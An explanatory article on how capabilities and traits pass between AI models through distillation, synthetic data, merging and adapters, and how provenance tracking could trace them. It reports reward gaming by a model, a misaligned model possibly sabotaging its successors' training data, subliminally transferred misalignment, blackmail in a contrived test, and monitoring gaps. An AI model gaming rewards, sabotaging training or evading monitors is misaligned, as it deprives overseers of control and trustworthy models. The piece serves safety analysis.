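# How capabilities pass from unmonitored AI models into monitored agents, and how provenance tracking can detect it

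## What does it mean for a capability to enter a fleet from a model nobody checked?

Capability transfer is the passing of a skill from one AI model to another during development. It happens routinely when companies use a large, expensive model to help produce a smaller one for customers. It becomes a safety problem when a company tests and monitors the models it deploys but not all the models that helped make them. Provenance tracking means keeping a record of which models, datasets and added parts went into a finished model, so that someone can trace a skill to its source and find out whether anyone tested that source.

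### Models, agents and what their overseers can observe

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, more specific datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward signal adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

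Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw signs in February 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began. Anyone who keeps a discarded version like that can still use it to answer questions and write training data.

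An agent is a model with permission to take a series of actions using tools such as a command line or a browser. A fleet is the set of agents an organisation has deployed. In a monitored fleet, the organisation evaluated the models before release and now logs and checks what the agents do.

Those two safeguards observe different things, and monitoring covers behaviour. Anthropic now runs a classifier on its high-risk tests that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Other automated monitors read transcripts afterwards. Neither kind of monitor can detect a skill that no task has called for, because it leaves nothing in the log. Anthropic also concluded that its earlier monitoring had missed some evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

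Per-model evaluation covers the other half. Testers check whether a finished model can do dangerous things, usually before its release. Anthropic's testers, for instance, tested Claude Mythos 5 on writing software exploits and found it far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test estimates what one set of weights can do, but neither the test nor a log of actions shows where the skill came from.

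### Where unchecked models come from

A model is unmonitored if nobody logs or reviews its outputs and use. It might be an internal checkpoint, a specialist that a lab trained only to teach other models, or a third party's model with an unknown history. It might also be an open-weight model, since anyone can download one and run copies on private systems "beyond monitoring", in the words of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

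Large labs typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists making training data among the internal uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear to outsiders whether internal systems get the same systematic testing as released ones. Model outputs do reach products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training materials. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes one researcher who expects labs to keep their largest base models private and distil them into the cheaper ones they serve.

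A model that has been tested can still produce text that nobody reviews, so whoever runs a fleet has to ask about both testing and monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff use an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding and data generation. The company did assess it, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. In a separate case, a misapplied internal flag switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging for eleven months on platforms where about 50,000 contractors conversed with Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

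### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a version of this definition from philosophy, in which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A model may be able to break into a server but never do so unasked, while a weaker model may often try and fail.

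The difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do is measurable. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that models with similar capabilities performed predictably differently because their propensities differed. One could in principle look for either property inside the network, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that practically all useful assessments still work from behaviour, so nobody can read a model's skills off its weights. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a model that never does something may be either unwilling or unable to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both capabilities and propensities, and concedes that current tests cannot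 rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Much of the evidence on transfer concerns propensities. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), for example, a student model picked up its teacher's unsafe preference for certain actions, even though the researchers had removed signs of that preference from the training examples. But a student can come to prefer risky commands without learning a skill it lacked, so evidence that propensities transfer is not automatically evidence that capabilities do.

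### Four routes

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, either from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities for each next token. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. A developer can also use several teachers. Synthetic data is a broader category that includes any training material a model wrote, selected or graded. Model merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without further training. The simplest method is to average them.

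An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. The usual form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter for it stores only 131,072, so the adapter is small enough to share as a separate file.

| Route | What physically moves | Access needed to the source | Must both models share a base? |
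|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Text, or probabilities for each next token | For text, the ability to send prompts; for probabilities, the weights or an interface that exposes them | No, though matching probabilities is much simpler if both use the same tokens |
| Synthetic data | Text, or only grades and selections | The ability to send prompts, or just a copy of a dataset | No |
| Model merging | Complete sets of weights | A full copy of the weights | In practice, usually yes |
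| Adapter sharing | A small file of added weights | The adapter file | Normally yes: an adapter fits the base it grew up on |

An important qualification to the "no" entries is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Anthropic's researchers had a teacher that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In that experiment, the teacher and student started from the same base model.

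Grading deserves more suspicion than it gets, because a model that only scores other models' answers can determine what a student model learns without any of its own text entering the training set. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using its scores as the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

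All four routes change the weights that an agent runs on, but an agent can also gain skills without any change to its weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that packages a strong agent's abilities as reusable tools, which smaller agents then call. A record of only weights and training data would not show this transfer.

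### A coding agent with two unchecked ancestors

Suppose a company runs a fleet of coding agents, each made of a base model plus an adapter. The company evaluated the base model thoroughly and has the report on file. Its engineers then want the agents to get better at repairing large programs. They take an internal checkpoint, saved partway through the training of a bigger model, and have it write 50,000 worked repairs, which a second model grades. Nobody has tested either model. The engineers keep the best fifth of the repairs, train the adapter on them and ship it.

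Here the capability passes first through synthetic data and then through an adapter. The evaluation report is still accurate for the base model, but the fleet runs that model with the adapter added. Finding bugs and finding exploitable flaws take much the same knowledge, so if the checkpoint was good at finding exploitable flaws, the adapter may have picked up some of that skill. The monitors would log thousands of ordinary repairs. The grader's influence is even harder to spot, because the only trace of it is which 40,000 repairs are missing.

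The agent's lineage is all the models, adapters and datasets it descends from. Here, that means the base model, the adapter, the file of repairs, the checkpoint, the grader, and whatever went into each of those. A provenance record is a verifiable document of that lineage and of the tests done on each ancestor. This company's record would have two blank entries, and a reviewer needs to see them.

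### Measuring how much moved

One convenient measure is the gap recovered, the student's gain divided by the initial difference between teacher and student:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

If a student solves 20% of a set of tasks before training and 50% after, and its teacher solves 80%, the student has gained 30 points and recovered half of the 60-point gap.

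The fraction of the gap recovered should be reported with the raw scores, because it doesn't show how much the student improved. A student that goes from 20% to 23% under a teacher at 24% has recovered three quarters of the gap but learned almost nothing, while one that recovers a tenth of a very wide gap may have crossed a threshold its evaluators cared about. The fraction also doesn't show that the teacher caused the improvement, since further training on any decent material might have raised the score. Testing this requires a comparison student trained on the same tasks without the teacher's answers. The fraction can also exceed 100%, because a student sometimes ends up above its teacher.

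### Accident, intent and sabotage

Transfer can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. Those mentions also became more common in responses without the personality, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing such metaphors were used for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the word more than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

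The goblin example involves a propensity, and so does a more serious one. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced two traits largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning answers: a tendency towards blackmail in a contrived test, and a refusal to believe that the year was 2026. Dropping the prompts most closely tied to each trait had almost no effect.

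People also transfer capabilities on purpose, mostly for legitimate reasons. Labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, for example. The illegitimate form is extracting capabilities from a competitor's model. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October, early evidence suggested new countermeasures had cut this extraction by 90 to 99%. Even a deliberate transfer usually passes on more than people intended. The engineers in the coding example meant to transfer program repair, and anything else the model picked up was accidental.

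The remaining possibility is that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers would reject, tampers with its successors' training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats this as one of six risk pathways for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily to generate data. Anthropic judged such an attempt unlikely because it had seen essentially no sign of a motive. But it rated its own data review as only a weak safeguard, since its automatic filters cover much of the training data but not all of it. The same document sets aside "natural" transfer, in which later models take on Mythos Preview's tendencies simply by training on its outputs. The company calls this a known effect that future safety work is likely to allow for.

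How far provenance records can be trusted depends on why the capability was transferred. Honest engineers will record where their data came from if they have a form for it, but a lab that trained on a rival's outputs has a strong reason to leave out the teacher model's name. Records also offer little protection against a misaligned model that could have written or edited them.

### Has it happened?

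There appears to be no public case of a monitored fleet acquiring a dangerous capability from an untested model. The closest case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026 that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. TechInformed reported in August 2026 that government testers had found Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directed it and gave it a foothold. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

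This is weak evidence for the scenario in the coding example, because here the tested model was the teacher rather than the student. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of Kimi K3's hacking skill came from Claude. Fable 5 also passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its filters detect them, so its answers were probably a poor source of that skill.

The absence of a known case may not be very reassuring. OpenAI's staff and users noticed the goblins because the word was odd and easy to see. An ability to find exploitable flaws would not show up in a coding agent's everyday repairs, and a company that kept no record of the models its adapter was derived from could not trace the ability even after an incident.

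## How much of a stronger model's skill does distillation pass on?

In the best-documented cases, distillation passes on nearly all of the stronger model's skill. When a student and its teacher started from the same base model and the teacher then had an extra round of specialised training, the student has often matched or slightly outperformed the teacher. Results are less consistent when the student is much smaller than the teacher, and a better teacher can then produce a worse student. How much skill is passed on also depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's text, the teacher's probabilities, or the teacher's scores for text that the student wrote.

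### Three losses

Each training update is meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. In the formulas below, q(v) is the teacher's probability that the next token is v, p(v) is the student's, and log is the natural logarithm.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Each update raises the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote:

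text loss = −Σ log p(yₜ), summed over the teacher's tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ …

Matching probabilities uses more of what the teacher computes, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole list of next-token probabilities at every position. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's:

forward KL = Σ q(v) × log[q(v) / p(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

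Developers sometimes flatten both lists first, by dividing the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature.

In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each position, given everything the student has written so far. The usual loss swaps the two models' places in the formula, which makes it the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)], at each position of the student's own text

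A student trained only on a teacher's text has no training examples of its own mistakes. Once it makes one in use, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and the errors compound. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on what the teacher would do from that point.

### One token by hand

Suppose the text so far is "The test failed because the file was", and the vocabulary has only three words: "missing", "empty" and "locked". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The student gives them 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, so its main error is giving "locked" too high a probability.

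Under text training, the teacher will most likely write "missing", and the loss is −log 0.40 = 0.92. The update raises "missing" and lowers the other two words. That is right for "locked" but wrong for "empty", which the student already underrates. Over many samples such errors cancel out, since the teacher writes "empty" a quarter of the time. The average loss comes to 1.09, of which 0.75 is the teacher's own uncertainty, and no student can remove that part. The remaining 0.34 is the forward KL:

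0.70 × log(0.70/0.40) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.40) = 0.392 + 0.056 − 0.104 = 0.344

On the same prompts and answers, a model's text carries a noisier version of the signal in its probabilities. Hiding the probabilities makes copying the model slower and more expensive, but training on enough text produces the same result.

The reverse KL weighs the words by how often the student would use them:

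0.40 × log(0.40/0.70) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.25) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.05) = −0.224 − 0.045 + 0.832 = 0.563

Almost all of the loss now comes from "locked", the word that the student overuses. A change in the student can also improve one measure while worsening the other. If the student's probabilities move to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its forward KL rises from 0.344 to 0.650, because it has all but lost "empty", while its reverse KL falls from 0.563 to 0.281. Engineers call reverse KL mode-seeking because it pulls a student towards the teacher's most likely continuation and penalises it fairly lightly for neglecting the others. That suits a developer who cares more about a skill working reliably than about keeping every variant of it.

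A version that needs less computation uses only the word the student wrote, so the teacher provides one number per token. If that word was "locked", the signal is log(0.05/0.40) = −2.08, and the update makes that word less likely. If it was "missing", the signal is +0.56.

In on-policy distillation, the training text therefore doesn't have to contain any of the teacher's words. Someone who searched it for signs of the teacher would find only the student's writing. Similarly, the grader in the coding example left no trace except the missing repairs.

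### Style and ability

In 2023, student models seemed to pick up their teacher's style and little else. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

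DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model gave strong evidence that distillation can pass on substantial reasoning skill. The company fine-tuned open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored 47%.

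These two findings are largely compatible. The 2023 paper made an exception for well-covered tasks, and DeepSeek covered mathematics very thoroughly, with the intermediate steps written out. Together they suggest that text passes on the skills it demonstrates at length, while a short, fluent answer mostly demonstrates fluency. If that is right, skills that consist of procedures should transfer more readily than a large store of facts. Searching a program for flaws looks more like a procedure, so distillation would probably pass it on.

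Training on text alone can still leave a student model weaker than its teachers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam, an open-weight model, learned from two specialised experts. Reflection first fine-tuned Beam on both experts' training data and on new examples the experts had written. Beam still did not match both experts, so Reflection used on-policy distillation to close the remaining gap. Reflection also found that the expert-written examples were important for reaching the experts' level later, so the two methods seem to work best together.

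### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The most careful measurements of how a student depends on its teacher come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with the students matching the teachers' probabilities. Their yardstick was cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that really came next in text the model had not seen, so lower is better. They found that this formula predicts a student's result to within about 1%:

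L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (L̃_S × d₁))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × [A / N_S^α′ + B / D_S^β′]^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | The student's cross-entropy after distillation |
| L_T | The teacher's cross-entropy |
| L̃_S | The cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on as many tokens |
| N_S | The student's number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary |
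| D_S | The number of tokens the student trains on during distillation |
| A, B, α′, β′, γ′ | Positive constants that set how much extra size and extra data help |
| c₀, c₁ | Positive constants that set how fast the penalty for imperfect imitation grows as the teacher improves |
| d₁ | The ratio of L_T to L̃_S at which the student goes from being the stronger learner to the weaker one |
| f₁ | A positive constant that sets how gradual that change is |

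L̃_S comes from a simpler law for ordinary training, L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ, where E is the error that remains however large the model or the dataset.

The distillation formula adds the teacher's own loss to a term for the student's imperfect imitation of the teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. At some point the increase outweighs the reduction, an effect called the capacity gap.

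When the teacher is far ahead of the student, the middle bracket is close to 1. As an invented example, let c₀ be 2, and let the last bracket, which depends only on the student's size and data, be 4. The formula then simplifies to L_S = L_T + 4/L_T². A teacher with a loss of 2.5 gives a student with a loss of 3.14. Improving the teacher to 2.0 lowers the student's loss to 3.00, but improving it further to 1.5 raises the student's loss to 3.28. If a larger student or more data cuts the 4 to 1, the best teacher has a loss of about 1.26. A larger student can therefore make use of a stronger teacher, while a student that is too small does badly both because it imitates less well and because it needs a weaker teacher.

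The measurements are consistent with this. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as teachers improved, so students matched better teachers less closely. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the difference in learning capacity matters, and that a difference in size is only one case of this.

Because every constant in the formula is positive, it can never give a student a lower loss than its teacher. Some students in the same experiments did beat their teachers, so the formula is a good approximation but not evidence that a student can't surpass its teacher.

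It also seems unwise to treat the capacity gap as a safeguard. Average loss on web text is very different from skill at any one task, so a student could copy a teacher poorly overall and still learn the part that matters to an evaluator. Developers will also choose teachers that their students can learn from.

With enough data or computing power, ordinary training matches or beats distillation. If a lab would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, it should train the student directly. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's training budget stays below a threshold that grows with the student's size. A half-finished checkpoint or an internal specialist model already exists, so the available teacher that takes the least additional computing power may well be one that nobody prepared for release.

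### Many specialists, one student

Several companies have recently adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which mostly avoids the capacity gap. A developer makes several copies of one general checkpoint and trains each heavily in one area, such as mathematics or using a terminal, to produce a specialist. A general model, the student, then answers prompts from every area. A routing rule sends each answer to the relevant specialist, which scores it token by token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards that specialist's.

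Distilling several specialists into one student is attractive because training a single model on everything tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. Averaging the specialists' weights can cause the same problem, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from KwaiKAT, a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the specialists branch directly from the student's checkpoint and keep its architecture and vocabulary, so the teacher's list of probabilities covers the same tokens as the student's. *Intern-Med* (2026) applies the method to medical reasoning, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) offers an open version with three experts, for mathematics, code and following instructions.

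Five reports on large models illustrate the variety: KwaiKAT's, Reflection's, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and two from Korean companies, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Specialists | What the student learns from | Results for the specialists in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Several, including coding, search, mathematics and safety | Teacher's probability for each token written, plus a reward for correct results | Best teacher's score on 12 benchmarks |
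| Beam (Reflection) | 2: agentic and alignment | Teacher's full list of probabilities | Scores beside the student's on 15 benchmarks |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 12, including safety | Teacher's full list of probabilities | None |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 7; the chat teacher covers safety | Teacher's probability for each token written | Training-reward curves for 6 |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (KwaiKAT) | 5 | Experts' text first, then their probabilities | None |

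Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and storing a teacher's probability for each of them at every position would take about 26 gigabytes for one small batch. Upstage instead sends the teacher's internal values from just before its final layer, and the training software rebuilds the probabilities a piece at a time. Beam uses a similar method. The transferred values are temporary, so unless someone keeps the routing log, there may be no lasting record of which specialist taught what.

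A teacher also has to be close enough to its student to be useful. On long tasks, the student may produce text of a kind the teacher never saw in training, which makes the teacher's probabilities unreliable. KwaiKAT's training became unstable when this happened. To prevent this, KwaiKAT first uses the text loss to bring the student near the experts before on-policy training begins. It then compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. If the models share four of their top ten tokens, the overlap is 0.4. Low overlap reduces the weight of that token, and a long run of low overlap cuts off the rest of the answer. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a similar measure to choose teachers. Specialists that branched from the student start out closer to it, so a company's own specialists are probably more effective teachers than an outsider's model of equal skill.

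### How much the students recovered

Xiaomi published all three scores needed to calculate how far distillation closed the gap between the student and the specialist models. On seven of its twelve benchmarks, a specialist scored higher than the student before distillation.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
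| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

On the other five benchmarks, the best teacher was the student itself, so there was no gap to recover. Three of those scores rose and two fell, with the largest drop, 3.9 points, in creative writing.

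On six of the seven skills, the student nearly equaled the teacher or did better. The exception was web searching, where the student had the widest gap to close. It was also the only skill whose best teacher had learned from example answers instead of by reinforcement learning. One case is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered, if either did.

Most of the gaps are only a few points wide, so the percentages above 100 mean less than they seem to. Xiaomi also rewards correct results by default during distillation, so some of the improvement may come from those rewards rather than from the teachers.

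Beam is a useful check on that last point, since its student received no outside reward during on-policy distillation. The student scored 67.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, compared with 62.2 for the agentic expert. It also beat that expert on Terminal-Bench, by 80.1 to 77.7, but fell short on DeepSWE, by 40.2 to 43.4. In mathematics and science it stayed within about two points of the expert either way. Reflection gives no scores for the student before distillation, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap it recovered. Because a student can score about five points higher than the specialist that taught it, evaluators can't establish an upper limit for the student by testing every specialist.

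Upstage left out any reward for correct results because it reasoned that the specialists had already absorbed such rewards in their own training, and that the aim was to match them, not surpass them. The main text of the report gives scores only for the finished model, so we don't know whether Solar Open 2 did match them. The same is true of KAT-Coder-V2.5. For Motif 3, the curves show rewards rising as six of the teachers trained, but not how much the student kept.

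All of this evidence comes from a favourable case, in which teacher and student have the same size and ancestry and differ by one stage of training. It would be a mistake to apply a figure like 88% or 112% to a small model learning from a much larger, unrelated model. Still, operators should worry about the favourable case most, because a company's internal specialist models fit it so well.

The teacher-student comparisons also don't show whether a student picks up abilities outside its teacher's speciality, and this gap matters more for safety. The benchmarks measure skills that the developers meant to transfer and supplied prompts for. A specialist may well have other abilities, since Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved its model at mathematics and general reasoning.

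### Did anyone test the specialists for safety?

A specialist can be more dangerous than the model it teaches because it has been trained intensively in one area, sometimes with nothing else to restrain it. Motif 3's agentic teacher, for example, learned by working in a terminal for up to 100 turns or an hour at a time. Its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of how it did the task.

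The Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and KAT-Coder-V2.5 reports mention no safety tests of their specialists in the sections that describe them. The companies may still have run some, because technical reports leave out a great deal, but these reports do include details of memory use and batch scheduling. Xiaomi's comparison of teachers and student also has no safety benchmark, although the company trained one of the teachers for safety.

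The most likely explanation is that nobody thinks of a specialist as a product. Upstage describes one as "neither balanced nor deployable alone". If a company's rules require a safety evaluation before release, they don't cover a model that the company will never release.

Reflection comes closest to offering an alternative. It notes that its method lets a developer train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them, so a developer could test an expert for dangerous skills before using it to train another model. The side-by-side scores it published for the two experts measure usefulness in coding, mathematics, science, tool use, long documents, following instructions and factual reliability. A separate safety chapter discusses how safety training transfers and includes evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. The main safety result,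 that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, is for the finished Beam.

Having a safety specialist among the teachers is not a substitute, because the routing mostly assigns each kind of prompt to a single teacher. In Beam's case, the alignment expert supervised all the safety prompts and ordinary conversation, and the agentic expert supervised all the programming and terminal tasks. Some tool-use tasks went to one or the other at random, with a 60% chance of going to the agentic expert. A student taught this way might learn to behave like the alignment expert when a prompt looks like chat and like the agentic expert when it looks like code.

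Reflection calls this failure "split-braining" and tested for it by hiding hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The student's reasoning was about as good as before. But it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before it showed the alignment expert's habits. The company took this as a sign that some features of the agentic expert's training had become deeply ingrained.

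For someone running many coding agents, it matters more whether the alignment expert's caution persists when the prompt looks like a terminal task. The need for stronger cues weakly suggests that it might not always.

Even a list of the specialists would not fully show where the skills came from, because the specialists have teachers of their own. Motif 3's software-engineering teacher learned from successful repairs written by a model that Motif Technologies does not name in its description of the training. MiMo-V2-Flash's first round of fine-tuning, before the later specialists existed, used answers from in-house specialised checkpoints. Xiaomi also proposes repeating the process, with the finished student going back into specialised training to become the next set of teachers. After three rounds, a model would have dozens of ancestors, most of which no customer had ever used.

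## Can a skill pass through data that has nothing to do with it?

Part of a skill can pass through unrelated data. In one experiment from October 2026, a language model became much better at counting letters after training on another model's answers to ordinary questions, none of which involved counting or spelling. The student remained much worse than its teacher, as students have in all comparable experiments so far. The effect was far stronger when both models came from the same base model, as a company's internal specialists and their students usually do. Published distillation results cover only the skills that developers meant to pass on, so experiments like this one are the best available evidence on skills passed on unintentionally.

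### Preferences in lists of numbers

The earliest evidence involved preferences. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) turned a copy of a model into a teacher, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. In the owl experiment described earlier, they used a system prompt. They then filtered out any of the teacher's number lists that didn't match a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

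*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replicates the effect with a preference for cats in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference did so in 2.9%. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1%. The student's preference therefore depends on which teacher wrote the numbers, since training on numbers alone didn't create it.

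Cloud and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, found the same effect with trees, computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. They also found it with misalignment, using a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They kept only the teacher's correct and harmless-looking reasoning, but students trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. In the version with numbers, they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models could not reliably find traces of the trait in the data, and neither could the researchers when they read many of the examples themselves.

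According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect tends to weaken, and sometimes vanishes, when testers use a different system prompt from the one the student was trained with. A student that shows no effect under a tester's prompt may therefore still show it under its training prompt.

### A classifier that never saw a digit

The 2025 paper also included a small network that acquired a skill this way. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and networks with thirteen outputs, one for each digit and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits from labelled images, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It could classify digits afterwards, even though its training included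 no digit images or labels.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, against about 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues reached 75.2% in their version, but only 9.5% when the student started from different random weights. They also found that the transfer happens in the inner layers. Training only those layers gave 73.1% accuracy, while training only the final layer that produces the extra outputs left accuracy at chance. All thirteen outputs depend on the same inner layers, so adjusting those layers to reproduce the extra outputs also gives the student some of what the teacher learned about digits.

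### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start with the same weights, one sufficiently small step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training input. In a simplified version, which follows Li and colleagues' derivation, the student at least never moves away from the teacher.

Let d be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's weights. The student still has the starting weights. Take any input, and let J be the table of sensitivities at those weights, meaning how much each output changes when each weight rises slightly. If d is small, the teacher's output on this input differs from the student's by approximately J d. The student now takes one training step to reduce half the square of that difference. With a step size of η, a small positive number, the student's weights change by

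s = η × Jᵀ J d

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of s and d, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. The total is positive if the two changes broadly agree and negative if they conflict:

d · s = η × dᵀ Jᵀ J d = η × |J d|² ≥ 0

The last expression is the step size times the squared difference between the two models' outputs, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if training left the teacher's output on that input unchanged. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the input. If the teacher's training was a single small step that reduced its loss on some task, to the same approximation the student's step cannot raise the student's loss on that task.

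For example, suppose a model has two weights, and training changed the teacher's by 0.3 and −0.1. The student trains on an unrelated input with sensitivities of 1 and 2, so its output differs from the teacher's by 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. With η at 0.2, the student's weights change by 0.02 and 0.04. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the student's distance from the teacher still falls slightly, from 0.316 to 0.313. The student then trains on another unrelated input, with sensitivities of 2 and −1. The remaining differences in the weights are 0.28 and −0.14, so the outputs differ by 0.70, and this step changes the student's weights by 0.28 and −0.14, making them equal to the teacher's.

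That case is unusually tidy because the two inputs complement each other perfectly. A real model has billions of weights, and the approximation gets worse as they change. But the case still illustrates why many unrelated examples can together convey a lot about the teacher.

If the student starts from different weights, the guarantee no longer holds. Its sensitivities differ from the teacher's, and part of the difference in outputs has nothing to do with what the teacher learned, so d · s can be positive or negative. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between different bases. It gives a condition under which transfer should happen, though people sometimes read it as the only condition.

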